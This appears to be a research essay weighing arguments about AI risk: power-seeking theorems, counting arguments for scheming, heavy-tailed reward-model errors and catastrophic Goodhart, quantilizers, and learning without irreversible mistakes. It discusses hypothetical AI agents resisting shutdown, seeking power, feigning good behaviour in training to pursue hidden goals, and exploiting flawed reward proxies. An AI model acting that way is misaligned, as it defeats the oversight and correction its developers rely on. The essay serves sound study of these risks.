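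The first half of this conjecture is plausible, since an algorithm that can be directed at many tasks is more useful. But if a mistaken reward can lead such an agent out of the room, a correct one can lead it where the developers want. The theorem still counts settings, and developers do not choose settings at random. Turner and Tadepalli list an AI aligned with human interests as a case where their results are not concerning. They also call it speculation that different rewards would give a trained agent different internal goals. Reward changes a network during training, but the network does not necessarily end up trying to obtain reward.

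### Random desires

Gallow asks what would follow if an intelligent agent's desires were random. Gallow thinks it fair to doubt this, because an AI trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary, but accepts it for the sake of argument. Each way the world could turn out gets a score for how well it satisfies the agent. Gallow assumes that every score has the same expected value, that each is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it, and that knowing one score gives no information about any other.

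It follows that for any two options, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. For example, if it must decide only whether to seize a power station, and no further choices follow, it is equally likely to seize it or not. With three or more options, the agent is more likely to choose those with predictable results, provided that the scores also follow identical bell curves. The value of an unpredictable option is an average over many possible worlds, and averages tend to fall near the middle, so such an option is less often the best or the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three options, the chances of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%.

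An agent with random desires is also more likely to make choices that leave it more options later, as at the fork. A beats any one outcome on the right half the time, but it beats the best of the three only a quarter of the time. A similar argument suggests that the agent will often protect its present desires. Suppose changing them would lead it to choose A later, while keeping them would let it choose between A and B. Even if it cares about the change itself, it is comparing one random score with the better of two others. If all three scores come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

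So Gallow finds some truth in the thesis, but thinks these tendencies give at best weak support for expecting catastrophe. Having more choices later is different from being likely to survive, though people often confuse the two. In one example, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and it faces the same decision again after each round it survives. An agent with random desires will probably play, because playing leads to more possible choices. The example is artificial, however, since a real AI that stays in operation will normally have more choices than one that doesn't.

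Gallow's other reasons are harder to dismiss. Humans force decisions on the agents around them, so a world without humans might contain fewer choices. An attempt to eliminate humanity would also have very unpredictable results, so the preference for predictability counts against it. And a tendency can make an outcome more likely while leaving it unlikely overall. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

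### When outcomes resemble one another

Gallow's third assumption is that scores are independent, which is doubtful when outcomes are alike. Suppose B, C and D are the same room with a lamp in three different places. An agent that doesn't care about lamps gives all three the same score, so the right branch offers only one alternative to A and is better half the time. If the scores follow bell curves and those of B, C and D have a correlation of 0.5, the right branch is best 67% of the time, falling to 58% at a correlation of 0.9.

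The permutation theorem still holds mathematically despite this objection, but only because its count includes goals for which A is nearly equivalent to B and C while D is different. If A is shutdown and B, C and D are nearly identical rooms, few people would expect a trained system to value them that way.

Thorstad turns this point into a dilemma for anyone who relies on the theorem. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland gives the agent 97 possible final outcomes and the right branch still has three, the best outcome is in Dreamland for 97% of rankings. If real agents behaved as this count suggests, developers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that all 97 outcomes are much the same, the number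 of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and so gives no reason to expect it to avoid an ordinary shutdown.

A defender can reply that the things an AI could do while running differ far more than 97 ways of counting sheep do. That seems right, and it suggests that staying in operation offers more real variety than shutdown. But the defender is now counting only differences the agent cares about, which requires an assumption about its goals.

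Thorstad has two further objections. One is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. It suggests that agents will resist shutdown, which would help explain why people could not stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not show that an AI would try to disempower them in the first place. Power in the theorem's sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales.

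The other is that permuting an agent's values doesn't show how easily it could have had different ones. Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. One of the two arrangements of those values favours robbery. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, 18 of 24 arrangements favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

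The comparison is persuasive to the extent that training gives AI systems reliable values, as a good upbringing does for people. Thorstad argues that language models already understand morality well. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is evidence against the old worry that an AI would take such an instruction literally because it did not understand why doing so was wrong. It is much weaker evidence about a system's goals, since a scheming model would give the same answer. Thorstad acknowledges that a system seeking to disempower people would have good reason not to admit it.

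Tarsney, replying to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, defends part of the thesis in a more general setting. The agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximises the expected value of some random ranking of the final outcomes. Unlike the agents in Turner and colleagues' theorem, it need not collect rewards over time. In this setting, power is useful for most goals in several precise senses. But for many pairs of options, we cannot tell which gives the agent more power without knowing something about its goals, so the thesis cannot be used to make predictions about them.

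Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. In the fork, for example, a position from which the agent could reach any of the four outcomes is at least as good as either branch under all 24 goals, whether or not the goals are equally likely. This leaves out what the agent would have to give up or risk to reach such a position. If Tarsney is right, the thesis is most informative about the systems that people worry about most, and less informative about those with modest opportunities. Tarsney remains unsure about the wider case for catastrophe, because we don't know how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of an AI.

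### Counting the ways to scheme

The arguments so far take an agent's goals as given and ask what it will do. The counting argument for scheming is about which goals training will produce. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote it from *Scheming AIs*, a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that does well in training without scheming must have fairly specific goals.
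2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it reach a position where it can pursue that goal later.
3. Among the possible models that do well in training, there are therefore more schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Premise 2 applies instrumental convergence to good behaviour, treating it as useful for almost any goal. The step from 3 to 4 assumes that training is about equally likely to produce any possible model.

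Belrose and Pope respond with a parody that uses the same reasoning to reach a false conclusion, that training should produce networks that merely memorise their examples. A network that handles new cases correctly must compute a fairly specific function, whereas a memoriser can do anything on new cases, so there are more memorisers. In their example, networks learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. If training picked at random among all the functions that fit those 992 examples, a network would get a new problem right only about once in 20,000 attempts, because there are 19,999 possible answers. Larger networks also usually do better on new cases, whereas the parody implies that they should do worse because they can represent more functions.

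Networks that fit their training data but fail on new data are not hard to find. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on their training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new examples, even though many of the bad networks were close to the one it found. Training therefore does not choose evenly among the networks that fit the data. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner, first author on the power-seeking theorem, also rejects the counting argument for scheming, saying it provides roughly zero evidence.

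Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", for example, would give every event a 50% chance. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge, then draw a random straight line across the circle. The probability that the part of the line inside the circle is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose that part's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the midpoint at random inside the circle.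 A "random line" has no definite meaning until someone says how the line is chosen, and the same is true of a "random goal".

A defender of the argument could apply indifference only to underlying causes. If a model had a separate component that stored its goal, and the rest of the model served whatever goal was there, it might make sense to count goals and ignore the resulting behaviours. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to build such a component, because keeping abilities general enough to serve any goal is inefficient. They think a model instead learns many habits that depend on context, and that "goal" is a label people attach to the resulting behaviour. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. However, refuting an argument for scheming is not enough to establish so low a figure, and they give their positive reasons for it only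 briefly. One reason is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues.

### What survives of the counting argument

Carlsmith argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still do well in training, so without some reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith calls this the hazy counting argument. It does not assume equal probabilities, and Carlsmith finds it the most convincing version of the counting argument, while admitting that it is not especially principled. Belrose and Pope reply that one could argue the same about memorising, where experience has shown the conclusion to be false.

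A network that has only memorised its training examples fails on new ones, so developers notice, whereas a schemer also gives good answers on new examples for as long as it expects to gain from doing so. Neural networks' success on unseen data is therefore strong evidence against a uniform draw over functions, but weak evidence about how often training would produce schemers once models are capable of scheming.

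Other defenders say that the count should give simpler functions more weight. On this view, networks learn to add because addition is simpler than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers. They argue that unintended goals still outweigh the intended one, because many of them are at least as simple. Critics answer that the argument then depends mostly on the weights and very little on counting. Deception also takes extra computation, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and a cover story, so a training process that favours fast models might favour honest ones.

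The chance that training produces a schemer depends on both the number of scheming goals and how likely training is to produce each one. Suppose 1,000 scheming goals and one intended goal fit the training data. If training is 10,000 times as likely to produce the intended goal as any particular scheming one, the chance of a schemer is about 9%. If it is only 100 times as likely, the chance is about 91%. Estimating that ratio requires knowledge of how training works, because counting goals gives only their number.

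Researchers trained a simple agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. When they moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of training episodes, the agent learned the intended goal of getting the coin. Countless strange goals would also have fitted those episodes, so the result counts against the view that training picks arbitrarily from all the goals that fit. But the agent was much too simple to scheme, so the experiment cannot show which goals training tends to produce in a model that could.

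A reader of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* objected that its scepticism goes too far, because friendly goals are a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any reasonable way of dividing them up. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, but accepted that counting gives some evidence, and less of it the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems. The author drew a comparison with biology, where only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet the mouse-like animals that evolution produced have legs. Evolution selects for legs in many circumstances, but nobody yet knows how hard it is to build a training process that selects as dependably for not killing people.

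## Errors in the objective: noise, extreme values and hidden costs

A system can also do harm by faithfully pursuing a flawed proxy, such as a score that predicts which answers people will like. Write V for the true value of an outcome, U for its proxy score and X for the error:

U = V + X

Arguments about proxies differ mainly in what they assume about the error in the proxy. They may treat it as random noise, as the result of leaving something out of the objective, or as the most harmful error that certain limits allow. How hard a system can safely optimise its proxy depends on which assumption is correct.

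### Random error and the penalty for straying

Chatbot developers meet this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a base model that has learned to predict text, collect people's judgements of its answers, and train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. Because the reward model makes mistakes, especially on unfamiliar kinds of answer, they usually add a penalty for straying from the base model. The training objective becomes

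E[U] − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P/Q) over the chatbot's answers, where P is the probability that the chatbot gives an answer and Q is the probability that the base model gives it. For example, a chatbot that gives only the top-scoring 1% of the base model's answers, in their original proportions, has a KL of log 100, or about 4.6.

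Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that whether this penalty makes an imperfect reward safe depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Errors are light-tailed if the chance of an error above t falls at least exponentially fast as t grows. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and that value is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

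Suppose the true value V and the error X each follow the standard bell curve. The best policy for a given KL then raises the average of each by √KL. With a KL of 9, that policy appears to gain 6, but its true gain is 3. Half of the apparent gain is always error, as with the top scorer among noisy options, but further optimisation still increases the true value.

### How heavy tails defeat the penalty

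The result changes if errors are heavy-tailed, which here means that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy can then reach any average reward, however high, with a KL as close to zero as one likes. Such a policy raises the probability of outcomes with errors above a high threshold t to c/t, for some number c. Each of these outcomes adds more than t to the score, so together they raise the average by roughly c or more. The KL is at most about (c/t) × log(1/Q), where Q is now the base model's chance of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/Q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero as t rises.

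The table works this out for an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base model.

| Threshold t | Base model's chance of exceeding it | New policy's chance | Gain in average score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10^9 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 10^9 | 1 in 10^27 | 1 in 10,000 | 150,000 | 0.005 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the base model 99.99% of the time and otherwise produces outputs with extremely high scores. If errors are independent of value, those outputs are no better than average, so the true gain is zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The same strategy is an inefficient way to raise the score when errors follow a bell curve. Producing errors above 10 in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 0.48 and add only 0.1 to the average score.

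The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and KL are more likely to both keep growing, perhaps with real gains in value. They worry more about holding KL at a fixed target, as some RLHF systems do, because a policy can then raise its score by making rare errors more extreme while its ordinary answers get worse.

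Capping the reward prevents the catastrophe but can create a new error. Trading profits, for example, really are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would give an agent no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### What reward models look like in practice

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Most results looked light-tailed. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, but the chatbot's texts are closer to what a real policy would produce.

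An automated attack then searched for strings that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring string reached 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used this string in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise its average score by only about 0.02.

This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but it dates from 2024 and has gaps. The tests measured scores rather than errors, although light-tailed scores usually imply light-tailed errors. The search may also have missed higher-scoring strings, because there are more than 10^2000 possible strings.

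Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt. But when they trained a model to find token strings that a reward model overrates, high scores became more common than a bell curve would predict, even with a KL penalty. Neither result measures the reward model's errors directly. The second doesn't contradict the earlier measurements, because the theorem concerns the base model's outputs and these high scores came from a model trained to attack the reward model. It does show that a tail measured on ordinary text is a poor guide to what a determined search will find.

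*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail of the score distribution separately for each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. However, the scores run from 0 to 1, and "heavy" means that many answers score near the top, so these estimates do not test the 2024 finding.

Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied the scores that a toxicity detector gave to the outputs of four language models. All four distributions seemed heavy-tailed on the detector's scale from 0 to 1, but not after Zhou converted the scores to a scale without end points. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to change the tail greatly, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was about 30 times smaller. Zhou did not test reward models, but the same problems could affect measurements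 of them.

Zhang and colleagues also propose using the Rényi divergence as the penalty instead of KL. KL is the average of the logarithm of P/Q, while the order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average of P/Q, so a rare but enormous ratio raises it much more. The Rényi divergence is about 12, 28 and 44 for the three policies in the table, so the penalty now rises as the policies become more extreme. They prove that capping this divergence limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions.

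They tested this by raising rewards to powers of up to 10, which makes the tails much heavier. Under the KL penalty, scores on a second, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while under the Rényi penalty they mostly levelled off. But the second reward model is also a proxy, so these results are only indirect evidence about true value.

### Errors that depend on value

Light tails are reassuring only if errors are also independent of value. Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are, and give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of value but optimisation still stops helping. Value follows the standard bell curve. Outcomes with a value between −1 and 1 have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. Almost all the highest scores come from outcomes in this middle range that have large positive errors. The average value of outcomes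 that score above a threshold never exceeds 1, however high the threshold.

Dependence may explain a common experimental finding. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023 that optimising a reward model eventually makes true performance worse, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Hsu and colleagues found something similar on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They drew up to 1,024 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. As the number of answers increased, accuracy typically rose and then fell, even as the scores kept rising. Heavy-tailed errors could produce the same pattern, so these results do not show which assumption failed.

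In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell offered one reason to expect dependence. In their model, the state of the world consists of several features, each with a minimum level. People value all of them, but the proxy includes only some. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one feature can rise only if another falls. When an agent has maximised the proxy, every omitted feature is at its minimum. If one were not, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy includes. An adversary would also set the omitted features to their minimums, but this happens in the model even though nobody chose those features to cause harm.

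In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth illustrates this with happiness, x, and beauty, y. True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with x at 4.25 and y at 0. If both features start at 3, the total can rise from 6 to about 6.6 while there are spare resources, but it then falls to 4.25 as the agent trades beauty for happiness. If both start at 2, the total goes from 4 to 4.25, so the same proxy leaves people slightly better off.

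Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition under which optimising a proxy becomes harmful. Ignoring the features' minimum levels, the condition is that for any level of value, the set of states that are at least that good and that the resource constraint allows is compact, which roughly means that the set includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. This holds exactly when, for every proxy, true value can end up arbitrarily low if the minimum for some omitted feature is low enough. For instance, if beauty could fall to −10, the agent in Neth's example would finish at a total of about −5.7.

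Neth objects that the condition is too weak because it specifies what would happen if the minimum levels were low, but they may not be, as the case that starts at 2 shows. Neth also considers it too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lowest possible level, although a proxy can clearly do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth suggests two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest true value, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its minimum. If this holds, maximising the proxy never gives the best result. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are today. In the example, Actual Balance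 holds if both features start at 3 but not if they start at 2.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since we already know the agent will drive omitted features to their minimum. It is still useful because it lets the two sides argue specifically about how much the omitted features matter compared with what the proxy can deliver. Neither condition covers how soon the harm arrives. Neth's most practical remedy is to stop optimising when things start to get worse, which works if people notice in time and can still switch the system off.

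### Assuming the worst error

A more cautious approach makes no assumption about which actions the proxy overrates. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces Jessica Taylor's quantilizer with the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, a source of actions that are reasonably safe on average, such as the choices human traders make. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks actions by their proxy score, keeps the top ones that together have probability q under D, and picks among them in proportion to their probability under D. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the top 10% of what the traders might do. With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the traders, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser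 restricted to actions they might take.

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, the amount by which the proxy overrates it, and assume that this is never negative. Discarding the lower-ranked actions multiplies the probability of each remaining one by at most 1/q, so the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. It follows that

E[c under Q] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a) = (1/q) × E[c under D].

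The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whichever actions carry it.

No strategy with the same worst-case guarantee has a higher expected proxy score than a quantilizer. Suppose an adversary knows the agent's strategy S and can distribute hidden costs freely, as long as they average no more than k under D. The adversary's best move is to put the whole cost on the action with the largest ratio S(a)/D(a). That action then has a hidden cost of k/D(a), so the agent's expected loss is k times the ratio. To keep this loss to at most k/q, the agent must keep every ratio at or below 1/q. Within that limit, it gets the highest proxy score by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as it can and the others none, which is what a quantilizer does. If an agent ever picks an action that has zero probability under D, its possible loss is unlimited.

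### One bad action in a million

Suppose there are a million actions, all equally likely under the base distribution, and one of them has a hidden cost of 1,000. The table compares four strategies, assuming proxy scores follow the standard bell curve. "Best of 100" means drawing 100 actions from the base distribution and taking the one with the highest proxy score.

| Strategy | Average proxy score | Expected cost if chance places it | Expected cost if it is on the top-ranked action |
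|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4.9 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1% quantilizer | 2.7 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Best of 100 | 2.5 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Imitation | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If the cost falls on a random action, every strategy has the same one-in-a-million risk of incurring it. Quantilizing then loses almost half the proxy score without reducing the expected cost. If the cost is on the top-ranked action, the maximiser always incurs it, while the quantilizer chooses among 10,000 actions and has an expected cost of 1,000/10,000, or 0.1. This is exactly 100 times the base distribution's expected cost, so the bound cannot be any tighter.

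Best of 100 gives the same protection as the 1% quantilizer with a slightly lower score, and is easy to carry out with a language model. A KL penalty protects much less. The 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6, but another policy with the same divergence could take the top-ranked action 38% of the time and have an expected hidden cost of about 380.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a similar guarantee for agents that observe false rewards in some states. Suppose an agent picks at random among 100 states that each appear to give a reward of at least 0.9, but at most five of them actually give none. Its average true reward is then at least 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. As with the quantilizer, this bound holds even if an adversary chooses which states have false rewards, because the number of such states is limited.

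### When the guarantee does not apply

The quantilizer's guarantee also requires that the proxy never underrates an action. Suppose each of the bottom 99% of actions in the million-action example has a hidden benefit of 1, and each of the top 1% has a hidden cost of 99.1. The net hidden cost still averages 0.001 under the base distribution, but a 1% quantilizer now incurs a cost of 99.1 every time. Carey proves that a guarantee still holds if hidden benefits have a known limit, though it weakens as that limit rises. If hidden costs are limited and hidden benefits are not, either imitation or maximisation has the best guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee.

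Carey also compared quantilizers with imitators and ordinary reinforcement learning in three simple games, each with a misleading proxy. In one, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to hop. The quantilizers learned from the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. They achieved better true scores than reinforcement learning in all three games. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

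One of those two was a pinball game, the only one of the three in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee limits losses but does not promise an improvement on the demonstrators, which makes the result less surprising. There were also only 380 pinball demonstrations, so the top 1% was about four games, which is very little to learn from.

### Is the base distribution safe?

The bound guarantees a low expected cost only if the base distribution has one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where such a distribution would come from and how to estimate its cost. It also warns that making a quantilizer more selective may seem to improve performance until the quantilizer suddenly fails. The table shows how often a quantilizer would choose a harmful action if 0.5% of the actions in the base distribution were harmful.

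| q | Harmful actions spread evenly through the ranking | Harmful actions all at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% |

Developers who do not know which column applies to them cannot tell how far they can safely lower q. A record of safe behaviour helps only a little. If 10,000 human decisions have led to no disaster, the true rate of disaster could still be about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), and a 1% quantilizer could raise that to 3%. The record also covers only the circumstances in which people made those decisions. A trade that is harmless when one person makes it may cause a crash when thousands of copies of an AI system make it at once.

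In practice, the base distribution would probably be a model that has learned to imitate people, which adds the model's own mistakes. If no human would take a certain action but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, a 1% quantilizer could take it 1% of the time. The bound still holds relative to the model, but not relative to a human. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, also calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem. Sampling many answers and keeping the best avoids special training, but it still relies on the base model being safe.

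A long series of decisions weakens the guarantee further. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and a human would take each 1% of the time, independently of the others. A human would then cause the disaster once in a million attempts. An agent that applies a 1% quantilizer separately to each step could take all three every time, because each might be the top-ranked 1% of choices at that point. If it applied the quantilizer once, to whole plans, its chance of disaster would be at most 1 in 10,000. But developers would need a trustworthy distribution over whole plans, and they have far fewer examples of whole plans than of single steps.

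## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

A quantilizer limits harm by choosing among actions that people already take. Most learning algorithms find out what works by trying things, and the theorems that guarantee good results usually make the benign assumption that no single trial can do lasting damage. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly all of learning theory makes this assumption, explicitly or implicitly. It lets an agent ignore risk because the agent can always make up for doing badly at first, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards.

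One form of the assumption is the fixed limit on losses in Hazan's framework. When actions change the agent's situation, theorists usually assume either that the agent can get from any state to any other or that someone regularly returns it to its starting point, as in a video game.

The assumption can also be part of the definition of regret, the shortfall against a reference policy. Suppose an agent drives off a bridge into a river in the first of 1,000 steps, while a good driver would have earned one point per step. If both start on the road, the agent's regret is about 1,000. But some theorems use a definition that compares the two at each step from whatever situation the agent has already reached. Once the car is in the river, a good driver would earn nothing either, so the agent's total regret under this definition is at most 1, and it counts as a success under the theorem.

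*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state a trap if entering it permanently reduces what an agent can achieve. Algorithms that achieve low regret in the forgiving sense across sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a similar result about agents that are certain to act optimally in the long run. Unless near-perfect rewards are available, such an agent has to keep trying everything, so it is eventually either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself.

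### Heaven or Hell

Without the benign assumption, no learner can succeed unaided. Plaut and colleagues show this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions. One leads permanently to Heaven, where it earns one point per step, and the other permanently to Hell, where it earns nothing.

Let p be the probability that the agent picks the first action. p must be the same whichever action leads to Heaven, because the agent has no evidence yet about which one does. Over T steps, its expected loss is (1 − p)T if the first action leads to Heaven and pT if it leads to Hell. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Better algorithms and longer runs don't help, because the agent learns nothing until it has made the only choice that matters. If someone returned it to the start every 100 steps, it would lose at most 100 points before it knew which action to take.

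Replacing the adversary with chance does not solve the problem. If a fair coin decides where Heaven is, every agent loses T/2 on average. If the first action leads to Heaven 99% of the time, an agent that takes it loses only T/100 on average, but someone has to tell it the odds, because an agent that gets only one attempt cannot learn them from experience.

### Asking a mentor

The outside information can come from a mentor. In the 2024 model by Plaut and colleagues, the agent sees an input in each of T rounds and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving every round is therefore the product of the payoffs, and regret is the difference between two products:

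regret = Π μ(mentor's action) − Π μ(agent's action)

The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

Standard theory adds up payoffs and requires only that average regret per round shrink towards zero, which is too weak here. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in each round has a low average risk, but its chance of surviving a million rounds is 0.999^1,000,000, or less than 10^−434. To keep the total risk over those rounds to 1%, the average risk per round would have to be about one in 100 million. So the model requires total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, while the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help also approaches zero. Developers choose the agent's settings for a particular T, and an agent set up for a longer run has to be more careful from the beginning, so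 the requirement does not mean that risk falls during a run.

The agent also needs a way to use the mentor's answers on new inputs. The assumption that makes this possible is called local generalisation. If the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor did on input x′, the payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's own choice on x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number.

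Even with this assumption, the worst-case regret in the general case approaches 1 for an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. The proof divides the numbers between 0 and 1 into equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each, so the agent cannot infer the right action in one section from the right action in another. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle.

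Suppose there are a million rounds and 2,000 sections, L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. Even if every question settles a different section, the agent has to guess in the other 1,000 and gets about half of them wrong, which affects a quarter of all rounds. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 8,000, but 250,000 of them reduce the chance of survival to about 3 in 100 trillion. With a million sections instead of 2,000, each mistake would carry so little risk that an agent that was wrong in every round would still have at least about a 61% chance of surviving.

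The inputs in this proof are random, and the result holds even if the agent knows all of them in advance. The agent fails because the mentor's policy consists of thousands of unrelated answers.

### Thresholds on a line

The positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of policies that is not too rich. Two measures of richness matter, and threshold rules show how they differ. A threshold rule assigns yes to every number at or above some cutoff and no to every number below it. For example, a doctor might treat all patients whose test result reaches a certain level, and only those patients.

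A class of rules shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling of those points. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Threshold rules can give a single point either label, but they can never label the lower of two points yes and the higher one no, so their VC dimension is 1.

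A finite VC dimension is enough when inputs are random. Suppose a learner answers yes only to numbers at or above the lowest number whose correct answer has so far been yes. It makes a mistake only if the new number is the lowest yes yet, which has a chance of at most 1/t for the t-th number. Over a million rounds, it can expect at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000 mistakes, or about 14.

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner that makes no random choices. The adversary picks each input after seeing the learner's earlier predictions, and at least one rule in the class must fit all its answers. With threshold rules, the adversary starts at 1/2 and says the learner's prediction is wrong. The cutoff must then lie in one half of the line, so the adversary asks about the middle of that half and repeats the process. If there are 1,024 possible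 cutoffs, it can do this ten times. If the cutoff can be any number, it can continue forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

A smoothed adversary chooses a probability distribution for each input rather than the input itself, and that distribution cannot give any region more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution. At σ = 1 the inputs are uniformly random, and as σ approaches 0 the adversary becomes unrestricted. After 20 halvings, the gap that contains the cutoff is about a millionth of the line. With σ = 0.01, the adversary's next input lands in that gap with a probability of at most about 1 in 10,000, so the halving strategy soon stops working.

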